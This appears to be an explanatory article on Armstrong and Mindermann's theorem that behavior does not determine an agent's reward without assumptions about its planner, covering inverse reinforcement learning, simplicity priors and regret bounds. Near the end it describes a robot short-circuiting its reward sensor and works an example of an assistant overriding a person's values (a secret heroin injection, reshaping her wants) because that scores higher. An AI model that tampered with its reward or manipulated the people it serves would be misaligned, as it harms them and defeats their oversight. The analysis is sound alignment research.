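# The no-free-lunch theorem for decomposing behavior into a planner and a reward

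## What it means to split behavior into a planner and a reward

The no-free-lunch theorem for decomposing behavior concerns how much we can learn about what a person wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that even knowing what an agent would do in every situation is not enough to determine its goal, because any goal fits that behavior if there are no restrictions on how the agent turns goals into actions. The result belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers goals from observed behavior. It matters there because one approach to making AI systems serve people starts with that inference.

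A student starts a paper a month early and has a decent draft by the last evening, then goes to bed and misses the deadline. One friend thinks she wanted to hand it in but ran out of energy, so missing the deadline was a mistake. Another thinks she enjoys working ideas out and never much cared about handing them in, so she did what she wanted. Both friends saw the same events, which don't support one explanation over the other.

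### The student's month as a formal task

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (the standard model of step-by-step choice) without a reward. It has a finite set of *states* (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of *actions*, a fixed starting state, and *transitions*, which give the probability that an action in one state leads to another state.

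The student's version needs three states. She starts in Early, with a month left and an empty page. On the last evening she is in Drafted if she has a draft and in Blank if she has nothing. In each state she can write or rest. Writing in Early leads to Drafted, resting in Early leads to Blank, and either action on the last evening ends the task.

A *policy*, written π, is a complete rule for what the agent does in every state, including states it never reaches. The student's policy is to write in Early and to rest in both Drafted and Blank. She never gets to Blank, so that last entry records only what she would do there. A *reward function* R gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1, and stands for what the agent wants. The two friends have different ones in mind:

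| State | What the student does | Drafting reward (write / rest) | Hand-in reward (write / rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | write | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Drafted | rest | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Blank | rest | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The *value* of a policy under a reward function is the expected total reward from following it from the start. In longer tasks, each later step usually counts for slightly less, by a discount factor γ, but this two-step example doesn't need one. Under the drafting reward, the student's policy has a value of 2, the highest possible. Under the hand-in reward, its value is 0, while writing on both occasions would have a value of 1.

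The *planner*, p, is a function that maps a reward function to a policy. It contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and limits. A rational planner returns a policy with the highest value. As an invented example, the student could have a tired planner, which in Early takes the first step of the best plan, and on the last evening rests whatever the reward function is.

A planner and a reward form a *compatible pair* when p(R) = π, meaning that together they reproduce the policy exactly. The rational planner with the drafting reward is one such pair. The tired planner with the hand-in reward is another, because this planner outputs writing in Early, the first step of the best plan for handing in a paper, and rest after that. So each friend has a compatible pair, and the formalism provides no way to choose between them. People usually prefer one. The *intended pair* is the compatible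 pair they would judge a fair account of the agent's wants and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair "reasonable".

The same thing happens with agents far simpler than students. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine whose whole algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The machine may want the first button pressed, and the switch overrides that desire, much as coercive brain surgery might. It may want the second button pressed, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or it may be rational throughout, and the switch changes which button it enjoys. Knowing the whole algorithm does not help to choose between these interpretations.

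### Why a copy of the behavior is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy perfectly. Such an observer can predict everything the agent will do and can learn nothing more by watching it, so it is fair to ask why anyone would also want to know the reward.

One reason to split behavior this way is to build an assistant that does better than the person it learns from. An assistant that copies the student's policy also goes to bed on the last evening. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, writes that a perfectly accurate model of a human leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To go beyond mimicry, the assistant needs a model of the human's mistakes to identify which parts of the behavior to keep and which to discard. A good assistant would finish the student's paper overnight if she wanted it handed in, but would leave her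 alone if she wanted the month of drafting and then an evening off.

Knowing the reward also helps in new settings. A rule fitted to one timetable is of little use under another, but someone who knows that the student wants papers handed in can work out what to do under any timetable. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a reward is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy, and easier for people to interpret.

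None of this matters if the only aim is imitation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a reward inferred for imitation need not match the person's real intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation. The reward does have to match them if the aim is to learn what the person wants.

### What stays ambiguous even for a perfectly rational agent

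IRL researchers knew well before this theorem that behavior underdetermines reward. They assumed that the agent plans perfectly, which fixed the planner and left only the reward unknown. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the remaining ambiguity into two kinds, representational and experimental.

Representational ambiguity concerns how a reward is written down. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant everywhere, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment; Amin and Singh prove this for rewards that depend on the state alone. They regard the ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They also include the constant reward in this category, but that case is harder to dismiss. An agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer any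 action, so every policy is optimal for it, and no amount of observation can rule out a constant reward. Amin and Singh exclude this case in their definition of success, which requires an algorithm to find the right reward, up to scaling and shifting, only when the true reward is not constant.

Experimental ambiguity arises because an agent's behavior in one environment may be consistent with two different rewards. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and pass through y whenever a shortest route allows. Rearranging the walls can settle which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent's choices show that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

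*Potential shaping* is a subtler way for two rewards to produce the same behavior. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the places the action may lead. Each step adds the potential of the state the agent leaves and subtracts the discounted potential of the state it enters. Along any path these terms cancel in sequence until only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every plan. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the idea to work by Ng and colleagues from 1999 and proves the invariance for an agent that chooses with some randomness, favoring better actions.

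In the student's task, if Φ is −½ in Drafted and 0 everywhere else, applying the formula to the hand-in reward with γ = 1 moves half the credit for the finished paper to the first day. Writing in Early now earns ½, finishing the draft earns another ½, and resting with a draft in hand earns −½. Writing twice still earns 1 in total and every other course still earns 0, so the new reward ranks all the student's plans the same way the hand-in reward does.

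The two rewards can rank courses of action differently if the transitions change. Suppose the student gets a co-author who produces a draft only if the student stays out of the way, so that resting in Early now leads to Drafted and writing leads to Blank. The original hand-in reward gives a total of 1 for resting first and finishing later, and 0 for writing early and arriving with no draft. The shaped reward gives ½ for each. The cancellation depended on the old transitions, so observing a rational student under the new ones can distinguish the two rewards.

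Observing a rational agent in extra environments can determine its reward almost completely. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can set the transitions freely. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Running these comparisons in parallel identifies the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and a binary search over the odds finds where it is indifferent. With d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao et al., 2021) shows a similar result for agents with a built-in preference for randomness, whose behavior in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

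Reward estimates are much less accurate when they come from a single environment. Amin and Singh simulated agents in mazes on a ten-by-ten grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After trying many mazes and settings, the best estimate they found from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

### Unknown rationality

Each of those procedures infers the reward from the agent's choices, which is possible only because it takes the planner as given. If the tired student is offered a choice on the last evening between a finished paper and sleep, she chooses sleep. An observer who assumes that she plans perfectly will conclude that she prefers sleep, and so will attribute to her reward a choice that came from her planner.

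Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third source of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two, which appears when the agent may be irrational in ways the observer does not know. They consider it worse than the others because watching the agent in many tasks need not remove it. Observations can rule out a combination of planner and reward, but they do not constrain the reward by itself. In the co-author case, the rational planner with the drafting reward writes in Early, while the tired planner with the hand-in reward rests, so one more observation separates the friends' two explanations. If she rests, the second friend has to give up his combination, but he can still hold that she cares only for drafting if he adds that she turns lazy around co-authors, which is a different planner with the same reward.

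The usual compromise in IRL is to assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better actions are more likely and mistakes are random. This assumption handles occasional slips but copes badly with habits. In Drafted, under the hand-in reward, writing is worth 1 and resting 0, so with the exponent left unscaled the student should rest about 27% of the time. If she rests on ten last evenings out of ten, the probability of that record under the model is about two in a million, and an observer who trusts the model will conclude that she never wanted to hand anything in. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that people depart from rationality systematically, and that repeated errors of the same sort distort the inference.

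One could instead try to write down the true planner. Skalse and Abate think that fully explaining how human preferences become behavior would amount to answering many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioral psychology. Christiano doubts that specifying the planner would be any easier than completely modeling human behavior. He grants that a simple model of human error is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but expects it to fail for designing a city or running a company.

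### Simplicity as a way to choose

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, the traditional advice, known as Occam's razor, is to choose the simplest. Applying it to planners and rewards requires a measure of simplicity that works for any object, and the standard one is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs x.

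A string of a thousand binary digits that repeats 01 five hundred times has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A string produced by a thousand coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a thousand, meaning that no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. There are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length, so fewer than one in a thousand of those strings have a program more than ten bits shorter than they are.

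The choice of language can change an object's complexity only by a bounded amount. A program in language A can begin with an interpreter for language B and then include the shortest B program unchanged. So the complexity of x in A is at most its complexity in B plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same holds with the languages swapped. This is what it means for a statement about complexity to hold "up to a constant". A constant of a hundred bits hardly matters when two objects differ in complexity by a million bits, but it can reverse their order when they differ by fifty. Someone could even design a language with a one-symbol name for that particular run of coin flips, and in that language the random string would be the simpler of the two.

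No program can compute K for every input. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard proof. If such a program existed, another short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity greater than n. For large n, that second program would be far shorter than n bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Arguments about the complexity of planners and rewards therefore bound one program's length in terms of another's.

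A *simplicity prior* is a starting degree of belief that gives an object of complexity K a weight of about 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. After a long run of 010101, such a prior favors the rule that keeps alternating over one that switches to all ones at the 1,347th digit, because describing the second rule takes extra bits to specify where the switch happens.

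A simplicity prior ranks pairs of planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. The prior matters more here than in ordinary prediction, where new data keep eliminating candidates. Compatible pairs all predict the known policy perfectly, so the odds between any two of them depend only on the difference in their complexity. If simplicity does not pick out the intended pair, further observation of the agent will not help. There was some reason to hope that it would, because a simplicity prior is generally enough to escape no-free-lunch theorems elsewhere in machine learning, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

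### How the result came about

In a 2015 post, Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem", which asks for an even roughly correct account of what a human wants, in any sensible form, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of how that human would act after every possible course of experience. He considered the problem wide open even with these advantages. Armstrong took it up in a series of 2017 posts that introduced the split into planner and reward. He says he first thought Kolmogorov complexity might single out the right pair, then found that it did not. His paper with Mindermann appeared in December 2017, and the NeurIPS machine learning conference published it in 2018 as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. That title shifts the emphasis from the impossibility of the inference to the failure of simplicity to make it possible.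 The final version dates from January 2019.

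## Proof by construction that any reward fits any behavior

The friend who thinks the student cares only for drafting can keep that view whatever she does, as long as he is free to change his account of how she plans. Theorem 1 in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper establishes that this move is always open. It has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
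- For every planner p, and every policy π that p returns for at least one reward, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

A planner that returns π for every reward proves the first half, because it returns π when given R. The second half assumes that the planner returns π for at least one reward, and any such reward can serve as R. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first proof trivial and the second "even more trivial".

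Such a short proof is possible because the definition of a planner asks for so little. Any function from rewards to policies counts, including functions that no brain could carry out and that nobody would call planning. Anyone who wants to escape the conclusion has to restrict the planners, and has to get the restriction from somewhere other than the agent's behavior. Behavior does exclude some planners by itself. A planner that returns resting in every state, for example, cannot belong to someone who writes. But it excludes no reward at all. (The theorem concerns an agent that never randomizes, in one environment, though neither condition is essential.)

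### Three pairs built from the policy

The planner in that proof looks contrived, but other pairs also fit. In their Lemma 6, Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs using only the policy. These pairs are degenerate, meaning that the method for building them is mechanical and gives no useful information about what the agent wants.

A smaller version of the student's task is enough to check them. Remove the Blank state, so that resting in Early simply ends the task. That leaves two states, Early and Drafted, and two actions, write and rest. The student still writes in Early and rests in Drafted, or (write, rest) for short. The three pairs use these rewards:

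| State | What the student does | Zero reward (write / rest) | R_π (write / rest) | −R_π (write / rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | write | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Drafted | rest | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |

The *indifferent planner*, p_π, from the proof of Theorem 1 returns (write, rest) for every reward, including the zero reward. If we pair it with the zero reward, the student wants nothing and her behavior is a kind of reflex.

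The *greedy planner*, p_g, takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward and ignores later rewards. It is paired with the reward R_π, which gives 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other. In Early, writing gets 1 and resting gets 0, so the greedy planner writes. In Drafted, the rewards are reversed, so it rests. Under this decomposition, the student gets exactly what she wants at every step.

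The remaining pair negates both the greedy planner and R_π. A *negated planner*, −p, does what p would do if every sign in the reward were flipped, that is, −p(R) = p(−R). When the negated greedy planner receives −R_π, the two minus signs cancel and it acts as the greedy planner does on R_π. In the table, it picks the lower number in each row, which is −1 for writing in Early and −1 for resting in Drafted, so this pair describes a student who hates everything she does.

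The same cancellation works for any compatible pair, including one that people would accept. If the tired planner with the hand-in reward is a fair account of the student, then negating both gives a pair that fits her behavior equally well. The negated pair describes a student who wants the paper to stay unfinished and starts it by mistake.

R_π is the drafting reward from earlier, which the second friend proposed as a sympathetic account of a student who likes working ideas out. The student may really be like that, so a degenerate pair need not be false. But the recipe would have produced a reward that fit whatever she did. If she had written on both occasions, R_π would have rewarded her for writing on both, so its fit is no evidence that it is her actual reward.

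### A perfectly rational account of any behavior

The greedy planner is shortsighted, which might look like a flaw in the agent. But a fully rational planner, which looks ahead to the end of the task, returns the same policy for R_π. The values of the four possible policies show this:

| Policy (Early, Drafted) | Value under R_π | Value under −R_π | Value under the hand-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
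| write, write | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| write, rest | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| rest, write | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rest, rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The student's policy is the best of the four under R_π, so she never errs, but under −R_π it is the worst, and she errs at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann measure such errors by *regret*, the value of the best policy minus the value of the actual one. A footnote in their paper gives the regret of the negated pair as −1 per step, but by their definition it should be +1.

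The argument for R_π holds for any task that has a fixed length or goes on forever with discounting. R_π gives at most 1 per step, and the policy gets 1 at every step from any starting point, so no other policy can get more, whatever the transitions are. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no end to the task, the policy's total reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, which is the most any policy can get.

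The construction needs a small repair when the agent's actions determine how long the task lasts, because giving up reward now may then bring more later. Take a student who rests in Early and would also rest in Drafted. Her R_π gives 1 for resting at once, but writing first and resting afterwards also gives 1, so her policy is no longer the only best one. In a longer task, stalling could be strictly better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) avoids this with a reward of 0 for what the policy does and −1 for anything else. The policy then gets a total of 0, and no other policy can get more by prolonging the task.

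*Unsupervised Behavior Extraction via Random Intent Priors* (2023) uses the construction to prove that, in tasks of fixed length, every policy that never randomizes has a reward for which it is the only optimal policy in the states it reaches. The result is useful there because it means that, for any such behavior, some reward will lead a standard learning algorithm to it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around, which also maximizes some utility function.

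Economists had already noticed that the same choice can fit different preferences. Their traditional method, revealed preference, infers what people want from what they choose by assuming that they choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe a bettor who has just seen a coin land heads three times. She turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. The natural explanation is that she wants money but commits the gambler's fallacy, wrongly thinking that tails is due. But her choice is rational if she likes betting on tails after a run of heads.

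Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a rational account can always match the behavior. They still prefer to explain the behavior as a mistake, because that explanation helps predict choices in new cases, whereas a theorist has to tailor an unusual preference to the choices after seeing them. R_π is an extreme case of this weakness, since nobody can write it down without already knowing the whole policy.

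Assuming that a person is perfectly rational does not settle what is good for her. Someone who shares whenever she can may enjoy sharing, or she may make the same choices only because she would feel guilty otherwise, and be happier if the chance never came up.

### Counting the planners that fit

Theorem 1 guarantees that each reward has at least one planner that fits it. A count on the small task shows that no reward has many more such planners than another. If one did, the behavior would still be evidence for that reward.

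Suppose that the only candidates are the hand-in reward, the drafting reward and the negated drafting reward. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of them, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. Here are three of the 64, with the policies that match the student's in italics:

| Planner | Hand-in reward | Drafting reward | Negated drafting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | write, write | *write, rest* | rest, write |
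| Tired | *write, rest* | *write, rest* | rest, rest |
| Indifferent | *write, rest* | *write, rest* | *write, rest* |

(The rational planner here picks the best action even in a state that its plan never reaches.)

Combining 64 planners with three rewards gives 192 pairs. To fit the student when paired with the hand-in reward, a planner must assign (write, rest) to that reward. It can assign any of the four policies to each of the other two rewards, so 4 × 4 = 16 planners are compatible. The drafting reward and its negative also have 16 compatible planners each, so 48 of the 192 pairs fit the student.

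An observer who starts out thinking all 192 pairs equally likely gives each reward a probability of 64/192, or one third. After learning the student's entire policy, the observer gives each reward a probability of 16/48, which is still one third. Unequal initial beliefs about the rewards would also stay the same, because for each reward, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the student's policy.

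The observer does learn something about the planner. The student's behavior rules out the planners that never return (write, rest). There are 27 of these, since such a planner assigns one of the other three policies to each of the three rewards. That leaves 37 planners, but all three rewards remain possible.

Nobody should hold a uniform prior over planners, because it is useless for prediction as well. If the observer has seen only that the student writes in Early, 32 planners fit each reward. Half of them have her write in Drafted and half have her rest, so the observer cannot predict what she will do on the last evening. The count shows only that no reward gets an advantage from the number of planners that fit it. Giving simpler planners and rewards more weight would fix the predictions, but it would not exclude the degenerate pairs.

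### The missing prior in Bayes' rule

To update beliefs about a reward by Bayes' rule, an observer needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the policy if that reward is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p).

The term P(π | R, p) is 1 if the planner turns R into π and 0 if it doesn't. So the likelihood of the student's policy under the hand-in reward is the total prior probability of the planners that turn that reward into (write, rest). Without a prior over planners, this likelihood is undefined, and we can't use the policy to update our beliefs about the reward. Under the uniform prior, it is 1/4 for every reward.

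Different priors over planners give different answers. If the observer is sure that the student is rational, the likelihood is 1 for the drafting reward and 0 for the other two, which seems to settle the question. If the observer thinks the rational and tired planners are equally likely, the likelihoods are 1/2 for the hand-in reward, 1 for the drafting reward and 0 for its negative. An observer who started with equal beliefs about the rewards now gives them probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

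For any conclusion about the reward, there is a prior over planners that leads to it. Suppose three planners have prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each returns (write, rest) for a different one of the three rewards and something else for the other two. If the rewards start out equally likely, an observer who sees (write, rest) will give each reward the probability of the planner that pairs with it. A different prior over planners would lead to different beliefs from the same behavior.

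Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the is-ought problem, Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. In their comparison, the human's reward function is the "ought" and behavior is the "is".

Current methods for learning from imperfect people still need an assumption of this kind as an input. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) learns from several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. It requires a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's behavior falls short of the best policy, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within the limit.

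Kim and colleagues scale rewards and values so that nobody can fall short of optimal by more than 1. A limit of 1 therefore excludes no reward, as in Theorem 1, and a limit of 0 assumes perfect rationality. Useful limits lie in between, but they have to come from somewhere other than the demonstrations. The paper's guarantees assume that the declared limits do not exclude any of the target rewards. Even then, the limits never exclude a constant reward, so Kim and colleagues have to remove it by other means.

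### The button-pressing agent

The small task treats the student as a table of actions, but the ambiguity would remain even if we knew how she worked inside. Armstrong's button-pressing machine, H, is an agent whose whole algorithm is known. H starts on button B0 and changes between B0 and B1 whenever the outsider presses the switch X.

Armstrong considers three rewards for it. One counts the presses of B0 and another the presses of B1. The mixed reward counts B0 presses while the number of X presses so far is even, and B1 presses while it is odd. Suppose that H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth:

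| Reward | Earned before X (6 turns) | Earned after X (4 turns) | Total out of 10 | What X does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 presses | 6 | 0 | 6 | overrides H |
| B1 presses | 0 | 4 | 4 | frees H |
| Mixed | 6 | 4 | 10 | changes what H wants |

The mixed reward, under which H never errs, is another form of R_π because it assigns reward to whichever button H would press.

Readers of the post questioned whether H wants anything. One compared it to a retractable pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone presses the button on top, and asked what the pen's values are. Armstrong replied that many human values are like H because random considerations of doubtful relevance sway them. The objection has some force against the post's opening line, which says that neither humans nor any other agents have values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. Theorem 1 proves that behavior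 does not determine an agent's values. Concluding that agents have no values would also require showing that nothing else could determine them.

Another reader, commenting on a later repost, suggested using evolutionary fitness to decide. If pressing B1 after X lowers the agent's fitness, then X has damaged the agent, and B0 is what it really wants. This is sensible, but it relies on a fact outside H's algorithm and assumes that an agent wants what increases its fitness. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that assumption for humans, whose goals are not the same as maximizing fitness.

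### Why more observation does not help

Once the observer knows the whole policy, every compatible planner-reward pair predicts the agent's next action with certainty, so seeing that action doesn't change the odds between the pairs. A clever test doesn't help either, because the policy covers every state, including any the test could put the agent in.

Excluding the pair of a negated planner and a negated reward requires an assumption about the planner. In the discussion under the repost, one reader thought a single everyday act ruled out negated rewards. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, whereas a negated reward implies a preference for being stabbed. But the sandwich is evidence against the negated reward only if making it was not a mistake, and a negated planner would make that mistake.

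Armstrong agreed that a few obvious assumptions would rule out the pairs he had listed, but he worried about the many other rewards that would remain. He thought that adding examples until only the right reward was left would amount to writing that reward by hand. The reader still expected a few simple constraints, checked against a large set of examples, to be good enough.

Looking inside an agent may help when observing its behavior doesn't. In the original post, Armstrong sets brain wiring aside "just for the moment" and warns that learning from it would take extra assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, which Bob can beat only with two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money.

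Alice may be calling because she wants the money and the cards favor her, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his manner suggests that he will. A program for the first case estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. A program for the second estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below half. Anyone who read the program could tell what she wanted, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. The parts of a brain have no such names, so whoever reads it has to decide what they stand for.

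In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Evidence against relativity would count equally against the angels, so no data can favor one theory over the other. This does no harm in physics, because a physicist gets the same predictions from either theory. The same ambiguity does matter for preferences, because someone may build a machine to maximize them. Given a suitable planner, the negated drafting reward fits the student's behavior as well as the other two candidates do, but an assistant that maximizes it will try to stop her from ever starting a paper.

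## Worst-case bounds on acting on the wrong reward

An assistant that acts on the wrong reward can do harm, and there is a limit to how far caution can protect against it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the limit for a related problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Whatever policy an assistant follows, under some reward its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. In symbols,

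max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R),

where π is now the assistant's policy and Reg(π, R) is its regret under R.

The proof pairs each reward with its negative. Under −R every value changes sign, so the best policy for −R is the worst one for R. If V is the value of π under R, its two regrets are

Reg(π, R) = (best value under R) − V,

Reg(π, −R) = V − (worst value under R).

Adding a policy's regrets under R and −R cancels V, the policy's value under R, and leaves the gap between the best and worst values under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of this gap. The gap is also the regret of the worst policy under R, so the reward with the widest gap gives the largest possible regret. Applying the argument to that reward proves the bound.

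A small task makes the numbers concrete. Suppose an assistant looks after the student's paper for ten evenings, and each evening it either works on the paper or leaves it alone. Its choice never affects what it can do next, so the task has one state and two actions. The most extreme rewards give 1 for one action and −1 for the other:

| Assistant's rule | Regret if she wants it to work on the paper | Regret if she wants it to leave the paper alone |
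|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0 | 20 |
| Always leave | 20 | 0 |
| Flip a coin each evening | 10 | 10 |

The best total is 10 and the worst is −10, so regret can be at most 20, and either fixed choice can have a regret of 20. Doing nothing is no safer than acting, because she may have wanted the help. The coin flip earns 0 on average under both rewards, so its regret is 10. Under any other reward, its regret is five times the difference between the two actions' rewards and never exceeds 10. By the bound, no rule can guarantee a lower regret.

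### From faulty sensors to irrational people

Everitt and colleagues studied agents that receive their rewards through an unreliable channel. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot's goal is to maximize the true reward, but it observes only the readings. If it avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, the readings for cakes may be the false ones.

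The theorem by Everitt and colleagues assumes that any true reward and any fault are possible. Rewards run from 0 to 1, a range they note is only for convenience, so the opposite of R is 1 − R. For every combination of a true reward and a fault, a second combination has the opposite reward and a fault that produces exactly the same readings. A robot cannot distinguish the two through any amount of experience, so the bound applies even to a robot that adapts to everything it observes.

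In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the person's behavior corresponds to the readings and the unknown planner to the fault. Even the person's whole policy rules out no reward, so the worst case is as bad as before. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the assistant to act in an environment with the same states and actions as the one where it observed the person, but different transitions. The bound then applies to regret in the new environment.

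When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted the paper to NeurIPS, one reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem, with the same statement and assumptions, and asked in what sense the result was "analogous rather than identical". Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier setting was unrelated to reward inference. The reviewer disagreed, since the earlier work is about whether an agent can infer the true reward, and still saw little novelty in this part. The reviewer raised the paper's score for its argument about simplicity, which the reviewer thought deserved the emphasis. Another reviewer counted the regret bound as one of the paper's two contributions.

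In the published paper, Armstrong and Mindermann credit the bound to Everitt and colleagues. They write that the earlier work "demonstrated" it, though they keep the word "analogous", and they offer no separate theorem or proof. The version titled *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* has its own proof, which uses R and −R much as the proof by Everitt and colleagues uses R and 1 − R. The reviewer seems right about the bound itself, but Armstrong and Mindermann add the step from behavior to rewards, which shows that the bound still applies after an observer has learned everything about how a person acts.

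### What the worst case leaves out

The bound guarantees that every policy does badly under some reward, but it doesn't include the probability that this reward is the true one. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the student wants it to work on the paper, and assigns the other 1% to the opposite reward. Working every evening has an expected regret of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Flipping a coin has an expected regret of 10, which is fifty times as much. If its probabilities are well founded, the assistant should work every evening, even though flipping a coin has the best worst case.

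Behavior yields the 99% only when combined with a prior over planners, so the bound is best read as a reason to want such a prior, not as a forecast of how badly an assistant with a good prior will do. One of the NeurIPS reviewers made the related point that existing methods perform well enough in practice, and with some guarantees, although nobody expects them to recover the true reward.

Having a prior does not remove the worst case. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that starts with beliefs about which readings are false, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximizes the true reward it expects. They make its task easy in several ways: the agent can never get trapped, high rewards are common, and at most two states in the proof give false readings. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best. In another possible world with identical readings, that state has the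 lowest reward and a different state has a reward of 1. With ten such doubtful states, the lowest reward is 0.1, so the agent loses 0.9 on every step indefinitely. This is also a worst case, and the agent may have had good reason to think that world unlikely.

Better data can help. If at most one state gives false readings, and the agent can check each state's reward from three different states, at least two of the three readings must be right, so the agent can trust the majority. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the agent learns the true reward in finite expected time. But this method works because the errors are limited to particular states. Everitt and colleagues expect that an irrational person, who may err systematically, will need different assumptions.

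### An assistant that changes the person

So far the assistant's actions have not changed the student herself. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and rewards to model an assistant that can change the person it serves, through anything from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. A person's policy specifies what they would do in every situation, including after such treatment.

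Armstrong works through a small case in *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*. An AI can secretly inject someone with heroin or refrain. Without the injection, the person chooses a feast; after it, the person chooses more heroin. The feast is worth ½ in enjoyment, meaning pleasure that people would generally endorse as genuine, and heroin is worth 0. In raw pleasure, heroin is worth 1. A third, "twisted" reward counts enjoyment if there was no injection and pleasure if there was. Three accounts fit the behavior:

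| Account of the person | Value without injection | Value after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with the twisted reward | ½ | 1 |
| Forced into heroin by the injection, with the twisted reward | ½ | 1 |
| Forced into heroin by the injection, with the enjoyment reward | ½ | 0 |

In the second account, the injection takes away the person's choice but happens to force the right one. An AI will inject if it believes either of the first two accounts, but not if it believes the third, which is the only one where the injection overrides what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann say an action overrides a person's reward if it puts them in a situation where their own policy does badly by that reward, as measured by regret, which is ½ here.

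This definition cannot detect overriding from behavior alone, because it needs a planner and a reward to start from. Armstrong points out that one could equally describe people as heroin-seekers whose rationality fails whenever nobody injects them. He also mentions measuring whether the person's behavior would change if the reward did. An incompetent person would act differently with different goals, while an overridden person would not. But this measure would count ordinary tiredness as an override, because the tired student rests on the last evening whatever her reward is.

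### Why overriding can pay

In the appendix's general model, the assistant acts once, at the start. It can leave the person alone, or it can choose any reward and turn the person into someone who maximizes it perfectly. It believes the person's real reward probably stays the same either way, but it gives a small probability, ε, to the twisted hypothesis that a changed person's real reward is the new one.

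Take ε = 0.01 and a person who, left alone, earns 5, the most possible under the likely reward. As an invented example, the assistant could make her want nothing except to hum at her desk. She would hum all day while doing almost everything she did before, so that the humming reward is worth 10 and the likely reward slips only to 4.99. The expected values are:

- Leaving her alone: 5, because the two hypotheses agree when nobody has changed her.
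- Overriding her: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4.99 ≈ 5.04.

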